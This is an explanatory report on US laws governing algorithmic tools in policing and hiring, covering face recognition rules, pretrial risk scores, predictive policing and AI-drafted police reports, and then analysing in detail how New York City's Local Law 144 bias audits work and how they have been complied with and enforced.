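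The Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020) requires an agency itself to test a face recognition tool in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects on people. Washington police must tell defendants before trial that they used face recognition, according to Hunton's *Washington State Passes Law Restricting Use of Facial Recognition Services*. Colorado's SB 22-113 closely follows Washington's law. In both states, police may not base probable cause solely on a match, and they generally need a warrant for live identification or persistent tracking.

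Virginia's law set stricter standards for the software. Vendors had to show a true positive rate of at least 98% in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender, and to resubmit NIST results every year. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, which covers campus police, also barred matches from warrant applications but let defendants use them as evidence of innocence. An operator who ran an unauthorized search committed a misdemeanor and lost the job after a second violation. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) applied the same test to tools for local police.

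The 98% figure protects people less than it seems to, because a true positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the gallery. Those wrongly arrested were harmed by a different error, in which the software suggests an innocent person when the culprit is absent. Only the requirement of minimal variation could cover such false positives, and the statute did not define "minimal".

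Virginia's 2022 rules have since expired. WTVR's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022) reported that the state had required express legislative permission for most police use in 2021 and lifted that near-ban a year later. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the 2022 act among those expiring in 2026. Since July 1, 2026, campus police have again needed a statute that expressly mentions face recognition before they can buy or deploy it, the same condition the 2021 law imposed on local departments.

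The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024) regulates how police use face recognition in investigations, but not the software itself. Police may search only for listed crimes, including violent crimes, trafficking, child abuse, stalking and some weapons offenses, although the list ends with a broad category for ongoing threats to public safety. They may not run a sketch through the software or identify people in real time. A match can establish probable cause only with independently obtained support, and prosecutors must disclose the system, the databases and the results that led to further action. If police break the rules on searches, courts generally exclude the result and the evidence that came from it. Anyone may sue to make an agency comply, though the statute does not mention damages. Each agency audits its own compliance every year and has to disclose the audit only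 to certain officials who ask, such as the public defender.

Maryland's approach would have helped Williams more than Washington's would have. A better algorithm might have ranked him lower, but even an excellent one returns innocent people if the culprit is not in the database, so police need other evidence. Maryland's rules, however, apply only to technology that an agency uses or directs. Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a match by the Peppermill casino, and the Innocence Project and the ACLU have taken up his case (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). A search that a casino runs itself and volunteers to police would seem to fall outside Maryland's definition.

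### Bans and warrant rules

Other states limit when police may run a face recognition search. Vermont barred police use in 2020 until the legislature authorizes it, and later made an exception for child sexual exploitation cases. Maine's 2021 law forbids most government use, but police can ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau for a search if they have probable cause to believe the person in the image committed a serious crime. Montana has required a warrant for most searches since 2023. Massachusetts requires a court order, on a lower standard than probable cause. Boston, Oakland and Portland, Oregon, followed San Francisco with city bans.

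These rules avoid the question of how much accuracy is enough, but they also cause police to miss some true matches. In 2019 James O'Neill, then New York City's police commissioner, wrote in The New York Times that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before, which returned possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. The number of arrests does not show how many suspects were guilty, or how many of them detectives would have found anyway. O'Neill argued that detectives treated each match as a lead, like an anonymous tip. Eyewitnesses also make mistakes, and a match can point away from an innocent suspect. Conduit Street's *New Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that Maryland's associations of police chiefs and sheriffs supported legislation similar to the state's policy.

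### Whether police follow the rules

The argument that a match is only a lead depends on officers treating it as one. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Days later Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police could not be trusted with the tool and that it would be too dangerous even if fully accurate. The Post also found that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to run searches that their own cities prohibited. It reported that New Orleans officers had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, despite a city ordinance restricting such use.

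Virginia required police departments to report their use of face recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. But when the agency surveyed local and campus departments, 3 of the 154 with usable answers said they had used it. Two had withheld the data to protect investigations, which the law allowed, and the third did not know about the duty to report. The agency therefore had no data for the study of errors by race or gender that the legislature had requested. Most departments that had not considered the technology cited a lack of money or staff or had never thought about it, and only a few cited the state's rules.

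### Risk scores before trial

Judges in many places see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A typical tool assigns points for facts such as age, past convictions and missed court dates, then estimates the chance that the person will fail to appear or face a new arrest. Supporters want the scores to replace cash bail, which keeps people in jail because they can't pay. New Jersey adopted risk scores when it nearly eliminated cash bail in 2017. Its pretrial jail population fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, though the scores were only one part of the reform.

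In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, the tool had labeled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true if the two groups have different rearrest rates.

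Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those with a high risk score and 20% of those with a low score are rearrested. If the first group has 500 high scores, 600 of its members are never rearrested, and 200 of them (33%) had a high score. If the second group has 200 high scores, 720 of its members are never rearrested, and 80 of them (11%) had a high score. A given score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups, but among people who are never rearrested, those in the first group are three times as likely to have had a high score. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on where police patrol.

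State laws differ on which of these problems they address. Idaho's 2019 statute requires the data and records behind a pretrial risk tool to be open to public inspection and testing. It also lets defendants see how the tool reached their own score, and bars vendors from using trade secrecy claims to prevent any of this. An earlier draft would have required proof that a tool was free of bias, but legislators dropped that requirement.

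California's SB 36, also from 2019, requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk assessment tools at least every three years, measuring accuracy and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. The law requires the results to be published but sets no limit on disparities. In 2020 California voters rejected a separate law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments.

New York's 2019 bail reform has the strictest written requirements of the three laws. A tool must be designed and used so that its results are "free from discrimination" based on race, sex and other protected traits, and agencies must make validation studies and most of the underlying data available on request. But the statute does not specify which of the two definitions that ProPublica and the developer disagreed over applies, and a tool will usually fail one of them if rearrest rates differ between groups.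 None of the three laws covers what a judge should do with the score from a tool that fails.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, whose police had been early users of the place-based program PredPol, became the first American city to ban the practice. New Orleans banned it later that year and Oakland in early 2021. Critics say that software that learns from police records sends officers back to neighborhoods they already patrol heavily, where they record more offenses, which then raise the next forecast. PredPol's developers said they left out drug crimes and arrests and used victims' reports to reduce this effect.

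The evidence that predictive policing works is mixed. In field trials published in 2015, researchers including PredPol's founders found that the method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a human analyst, and that patrols based on it were associated with a 7.4% reduction in crime. The news site The Markup later checked 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 and found that fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. A patrol might make a correct prediction look wrong by deterring the crime, but Plainfield's police captain said that officers rarely used the predictions. Most bans on predictive policing still come from cities, and they generally allow police to map past crimes.

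### Police reports drafted by AI

In 2024 the police equipment company Axon began selling Draft One, which uses a language model to draft police reports from body camera audio. Police want it because officers spend hours on paperwork, but a randomized trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no significant saving in time. Prosecutors worry that an officer who testifies from a report years later may mistake the software's errors for memories. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that it would not accept such reports. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. An officer will catch an error like that, but might miss a plausible one, such as an invented "he said yes".

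Utah's SB 180 (2025) requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. A report written with it must carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify having checked it for accuracy. Under California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, the report must name the program and carry a notice on every page, and the officer must sign to verify the facts. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on. Draft One did not keep its drafts by default, so a defense lawyer could not tell which words came from the officer. A lawyer who has the draft and the footage can compare them with the final report. Neither state requires anyone to test how often the software makes factual errors, or whether it makes more errors with some accents and dialects than with others.

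## 2021 to 2023: how New York City's bias audit of hiring tools works

Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools in New York City. The City Council passed it on November 10, 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The city's Public Advocate called it the first law of its kind in the nation (*Artificially Inevitable*, 2026).

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids an employer or employment agency to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer or agency has posted a summary of the results. Employers and agencies must also notify candidates. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but it left many details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it. DCWP proposed rules in September 2022, rewrote them in December after comments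 from employers, vendors and advocates, and changed them again before adopting them. It postponed enforcement to April 15, 2023, and then to July 5.

### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. It doesn't cover spreadsheets, calculators or junk email filters.

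"Substantially assist" could have covered any score that carries real weight with a recruiter. The city's rules narrowed it to three situations:

- the employer relies on the software's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that someone reached in another way.

Under this test, coverage can depend on how an employer defines its criteria. If a software score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, the tool falls outside the law. If the employer splits the interview into two criteria worth 30% each, the score becomes the heaviest factor and the law applies, though the software has not changed. A recruiter who sees a score beside every application but follows no formula can say that the score was one factor among many, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.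 *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found employers have so much latitude here that a missing audit does not prove a violation. It also cites an analysis of the public comments on the rules, which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

The computer must also determine at least some of the inputs, or how much each one matters. A filter that rejects applicants without a nursing license because a recruiter wrote that rule would not qualify. The city relaxed a stricter technical test from an earlier draft to cover more software.

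The law covers screening at any stage, so a program that only picks people for interviews needs an audit. But DCWP explained in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. An employer can therefore use unaudited software to search a resume database and decide whom to invite to apply. The job must also have a connection to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

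### Auditors, notices and penalties

An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, is employed by the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep an approved list. A vendor may hire the auditor and collect the data, but the employer is still responsible for making sure that an audit took place.

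The employer must post the date of the audit, the date it began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The information must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The full audit report can remain private.

Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must state which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but the rules do not require the employer to provide an alternative process. For applicants, a general notice on the employer's jobs page is enough. Once it has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for later openings without waiting again. Applicants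 can also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where that data comes from and how long the employer keeps it.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each missing notice. Using a tool for 30 days without a valid audit could therefore cost an employer as much as $44,000. DCWP handles complaints about missing audits and notices, and the state comptroller later audited how well it handled them. Complaints that a tool discriminates go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

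### The formulas

The auditor's calculation depends on what the tool does. If the tool selects people for the next stage or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor calculates scoring rates. In both cases, the impact ratio compares each group with the group that did best:

- **Selection rate** = people in the group who were selected ÷ people in the group who applied
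- **Scoring rate** = people in the group who scored above the median for everyone ÷ people in the group who received a score
- **Impact ratio** = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

In one of the city's examples, a tool that screens resumes selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Men have an impact ratio of 1.00 because they have the highest rate, and women have a ratio of 0.979.

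The auditor must make this comparison for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The seven categories are Hispanic or Latino, white, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The combinations can reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the separate comparisons. For example, if a tool favors white women over white men and Black men over Black women, the overall rates for men and women may look equal.

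The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the makeup of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form, and on December 8 it voted to drop the reporting requirement, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Because the city law defines its categories by citing the federal regulation, an employer could argue that the citation no longer refers to anything. But a court might find that the council adopted the categories as they stood in 2021. The council could remove the doubt by listing the categories in the law.

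### Small samples and the four-fifths rule

The city sets no passing score, so readers of an audit usually compare the ratios with 0.80, a number from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

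In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). The city's formulas remain in force because they are in the city's own rules. The vote did not repeal Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had said that rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

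The warning about small numbers matters because an impact ratio does not depend on how many people the auditor counted. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 42 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. A standard way to ask whether luck could explain the gap is to divide it by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

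Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the overall rate, 162 of 600, or 27%. The gap of 0.09 divided by about 0.038 gives a z of about 2.3. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of samples. Statisticians usually call a gap significant when z is above 1.96.

A smaller employer using the same tool might see this:

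| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The ratio for the 60 applicants looks worse, but it is much weaker evidence of bias. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83, above the four-fifths line. But a sample of 60 is too small to detect even a serious bias reliably, so the tool may still be biased.

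In very large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is about 2.8, although the ratio is 0.96 and the difference may have little practical importance. Courts have used both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, which can give conflicting results.

The city does not require a test of statistical significance. It lets employers use other data if their own is insufficient for a "statistically significant bias audit", but DCWP has not defined that phrase. The wording is confusing because significance describes a gap between groups, not an audit. An audit of a tool that favors no group should usually find no significant gap, however much data it uses.

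### When the median hides the gap

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer has time for only 20 interviews and invites the 20 people with the highest scores, 16 men and 4 women. The selection rates are 16% and 4%, so the ratio is 0.25. The employer can still publish the ratio of 1.00, even though women were a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

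This can happen when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, described two groups whose scores both center on 50, one closely bunched and the other widely scattered. The ratio at the median is always 1.00, but with a high cutoff the employer would select mostly people from the scattered group, and a low cutoff would favor the other group.

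They also looked at real scores for 77,460 job candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and passed anyone scoring above 50. Comparing each model's scores by gender and by ethnicity gave 20 sets of results. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cutoff fell on opposite sides of 0.80 for at least one group, and in three of those four, the ratio at the median did not show the disparity. In one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff.

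Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which carries out these audits and may benefit from more elaborate ones, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the interview example. The median was an improvement on the city's first draft, which compared average scores. In the recruitment data, averages understated the disparity in all four of those cases.

An auditor could avoid the problem by treating the top-20 cutoff as a selection and reporting the 0.25. The rules do not clearly require this when a tool produces scores and the employer chooses the cutoff. Cen and Alur (2024) pointed out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

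### Other limits

An employer may keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.25 as long as it publishes the number. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) confirmed that the law requires no particular response to a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The published figure could help a rejected applicant bring a case under those laws.

An audit can combine data from many employers that use the same vendor's tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling makes samples larger but can hide discrimination. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another selects 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each employer's impact ratio is 0.50, but the combined ratio is 1.00.

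If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data instead, and the city requires only an explanation of where it came from. Some of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected used scores from a random number generator, so those audits didn't measure how the tools treat people.

Many applicants decline to give their sex or race, and the city does not allow auditors to guess, for example from names. The audit leaves these people out of the ratios and reports how many there were. In the city's resume example there were 250, and the ratio for Black applicants was 0.84. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the ratio would be 0.51.

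That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a ratio can mean little when many people are missing. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% could have been below 0.80.

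An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and rate, so a reader can work out the ratio. The exclusion mostly affects Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Because the threshold is a percentage, an audit of 100,000 people could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure, while an audit of 168 people must include the ratio for a group of four.

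A group of four people can distort the other groups' results because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate. In another of the city's examples, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, tying for the top rate of 75%. If all four had, the top rate would have been 100%, and the other groups' ratios would have fallen by about a quarter. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1.00 in 54% of the audits. The city's formula should make such ratios impossible, so some auditors seem to have excluded certain groups when choosing the highest rate.

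The audit does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants by lottery would usually have impact ratios near 1.00 in a large sample, though it would be useless for hiring. A tool with a low ratio might be measuring a skill that the job requires. The federal guidelines asked employers to justify a test with an adverse impact, for example with data showing that scores predicted important parts of job performance, but the city's audit has no such step.

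A tool can also treat individuals unfairly even when its selection rates are equal. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that make decisions, supplements the impact ratio by checking whether changing only the name on an application reverses the decision, and whether it lowers the score even when the decision stays the same. The city requires neither test. Its audit leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, although discrimination law covers all three.

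### The case for a narrow audit

A broader audit would be harder to carry out and check. To compare error rates between groups, an auditor must know which applicants would have done the job well, but employers never see how the people they reject would have performed. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) criticizes the impact ratio as a measure of fairness but accepts the reason for choosing it, which is that an auditor needs only the applicants' groups and the tool's results to calculate it.

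The simplicity also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Anyone with the number of applicants and the selection rates can recalculate the ratios and run the significance test that the city left out. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the reported selection rate did not match the number of people selected divided by the number of applicants. They could not have caught these errors if the law had required only an auditor's opinion on whether a tool was fair.

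There are also good reasons not to set a passing score. With a threshold of 0.80, the employer with 60 applicants would fail because of one woman's result. Employers might feel pressure to reach the threshold by adjusting scores by race or sex, which Title VII prohibits. Publishing the number without a threshold leaves it to discrimination law to determine whether a disparity is justified.

The required calculations are also only a minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes one group's method for auditing under the law. The method treats checks on governance and risk as necessary groundwork for calculating the ratios rigorously. The law does not require these checks, so employers have little reason to pay for them.

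This defense is persuasive for tools that select people, because the audit measures the outcome that matters to applicants. It is much weaker for tools that score them, since few employers set their cutoff at the median. The city could fix this, without complicating the audit, by requiring the ratio at the cutoff each employer uses. A pooled audit would then need a separate figure for each employer, making it harder for one company's results to hide another's.

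## 2023 to 2026: what employers and enforcers did with the New York City law

About four months after New York City began enforcing its bias audit law, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices that employers must publish, as Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned toward professional jobs.

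Each student trained for an hour and then spent up to 30 minutes per employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked everything the students flagged and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. The emails turned up two more audits.

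| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both a notice and an audit that met the law as the researchers read it. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and they often ran out of time. Only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits, because large employers also post privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits that look similar. Applicants without the students' training would probably do worse.

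### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

These numbers do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. Several of the seven possible explanations they list involve no violation.

| Possible explanation | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
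| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No |
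| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The third explanation matters most, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives a tool's score. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right. But several employers in the study told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt an employer, because the law also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion.

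Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers use covered tools. The 14 posted audits would mean a rate of 70% if 20 of the 267 employers with openings in the city used such tools, but 7% if 200 did. The 14 may also include audits that the law didn't require. One company posted its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool fell outside the law.

One company replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This suggests that the law changed the company's hiring without producing any public document, so a search for audits would miss the effect. Nobody can tell whether its human recruiters treat applicants more fairly than the software did.

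### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting audits that employers, vendors and auditors had posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing the 116 audits described in the previous section. The reports came from 31 organizations and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the two figures are loosely comparable at best, because much of that software only stores and sorts applications.

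Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports and found nine below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of their audits. The results differ mostly because the first study counted ratios and the second counted whole audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, one for each required group or combination, so if 9 in 386 ratios were low and the low ones fell at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

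The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the gap was between a nonwhite group and a white group of applicants. The others showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if some of the low ratios arose by chance in small groups.

The law requires employers to state when they first used a tool, but 86% of the audit reports omitted the date, and 62% did not make clear which job the tool was for. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In one of these, every group had the same selection rate, which is weak evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

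DCI Consulting Group produced audit reports on HireVue's hiring software for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and many of the figures in them were identical. The overlap may be lawful, because the city lets employers pool their data, but an applicant to Burlington cannot tell how much of the published ratio reflects Burlington's own hiring.

Companies also described their results more favorably than the evidence justified. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor certified that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

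The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 audits to follow only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have posted an audit that the researchers missed. Several posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. The city keeps no public archive, so anyone checking whether a tool has improved has to rely on copies that outsiders happened to save.

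### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who also audits city agencies, published a review of how DCWP, the city agency in charge of the law, had enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest account. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

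DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality and independence of the audits, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has ruled on the potential violations, and one company may account for several.

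DCWP's review found one problem, but its choice of companies was a bigger weakness. According to Timko and Schmidt, the 32 names came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit could not have been on those lists. DCWP told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but its review could not have found this most serious kind.

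Complaints could not fill that gap. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that DCWP had not received a significant number of them (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years.

To test how the city handled complaints, the state auditors called 311, the city's line for information and complaints. Operators sent the caller to the wrong place in 75% of the test calls, and one told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. According to the blog post, the auditors made 12 calls, three of which reached DCWP. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. The city never recorded most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

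The comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, train staff, track each complaint until it is closed, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits. It also agreed to use interviews, software demonstrations and document reviews. These would help determine whether the law covers a tool, because an investigator who watches a recruiter use it can see how much the score counts.

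DCWP resisted three other steps: researching why it received so few complaints, setting up a process for finding violations without them, and fully investigating the potential violations that the auditors had identified. It said it might review some individual cases. The three steps are the most likely to reach an employer that publishes nothing.

### A new commissioner

Mayuga had told the council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the administration that left office in 2021 had given it no new resources for the law. She described the agency's approach as "education-first". Her successor, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded DCWP's budget and staff, and the agency has a new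 research and analytics division for complex, data-driven investigations.

In a fall 2026 speech, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Its alert also lists pricing, hidden fees, subscriptions and customer service, so investigators have to divide their time between hiring software and these other areas. In their August 2026 review of the main developments in AI hiring law, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still chose the comptroller's audit for New York City.

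More money and technical staff would fix some of the problems Mayuga described, but investigators would still have to work out, one employer at a time, whether a given tool falls under the law.

### Why the law produced so few audits

The explanation with the most evidence is the law's narrow definition of a covered tool. Nearly all the employers that answered the Cornell survey said the law did not apply to them, and the rules give employers room to make that true. But only 26 of 391 employers replied, a small and self-selected group, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had good reason not to answer. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. That would cover some tools with little influence on hiring, but an outsider could then check whether an employer needed an audit.

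Reliance on complaints explains the lack of penalties better than it explains the lack of audits. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report missing audits, summaries and notices. But applicants usually learn from the notice that an employer used a tool, so employers that ignore the law altogether are the hardest to report.

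Poor handling of calls is one reason so few complaints were recorded, but it cannot be the main one. If real callers fared as badly as the state's test callers, the two recorded complaints would imply about eight attempts to complain in two years.

DCWP could investigate without waiting for complaints. The comptroller's auditors reached this conclusion, although Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. DCWP's reply supports the auditors, because the agency defended its approach by citing limited resources rather than limited powers.

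The size of the fines is the weakest explanation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for violating the law at $547,500 a year. That is more than the $365,000 that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, agreed to pay in 2023 to settle a federal discrimination suit. But employers had little reason to fear having to pay. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the state auditors, who could see the agency's files, found such actions rare. An employer with a 1% chance of paying the yearly maximum would pay an average of $5,475 a year. Raising the maximum would change that figure much less than raising the chance of an investigation.

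Fear of lawsuits may also keep audits private. An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.80 gives evidence to rejected applicants and federal investigators, so its lawyers might advise it to withhold the audit and risk the city's fine. In interviews for a companion to the Cornell study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. One employer took down an audit that showed low ratios for two demographic groups and did not answer the researchers' questions, though it may have stopped using the tool.

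The auditors' accounts are the best evidence that some employers withhold results, but they do not show how many do. The published ratios are weaker evidence of withholding than Wright and colleagues suggested. They pointed out that few published ratios were low, although auditors had said that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. But the auditors were describing whole tools, not individual ratios, and 53% of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one low ratio.

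If fear of liability is the main obstacle, one remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that protects employers from lawsuits over results they disclose. The city could not grant one against federal claims. A safe harbor would also disadvantage applicants, because a bad ratio is mainly useful to them as evidence in a discrimination case.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. That would give investigators a list to check and stop employers from quietly replacing old results. But an employer that decides the law does not cover its tool would still not register an audit.

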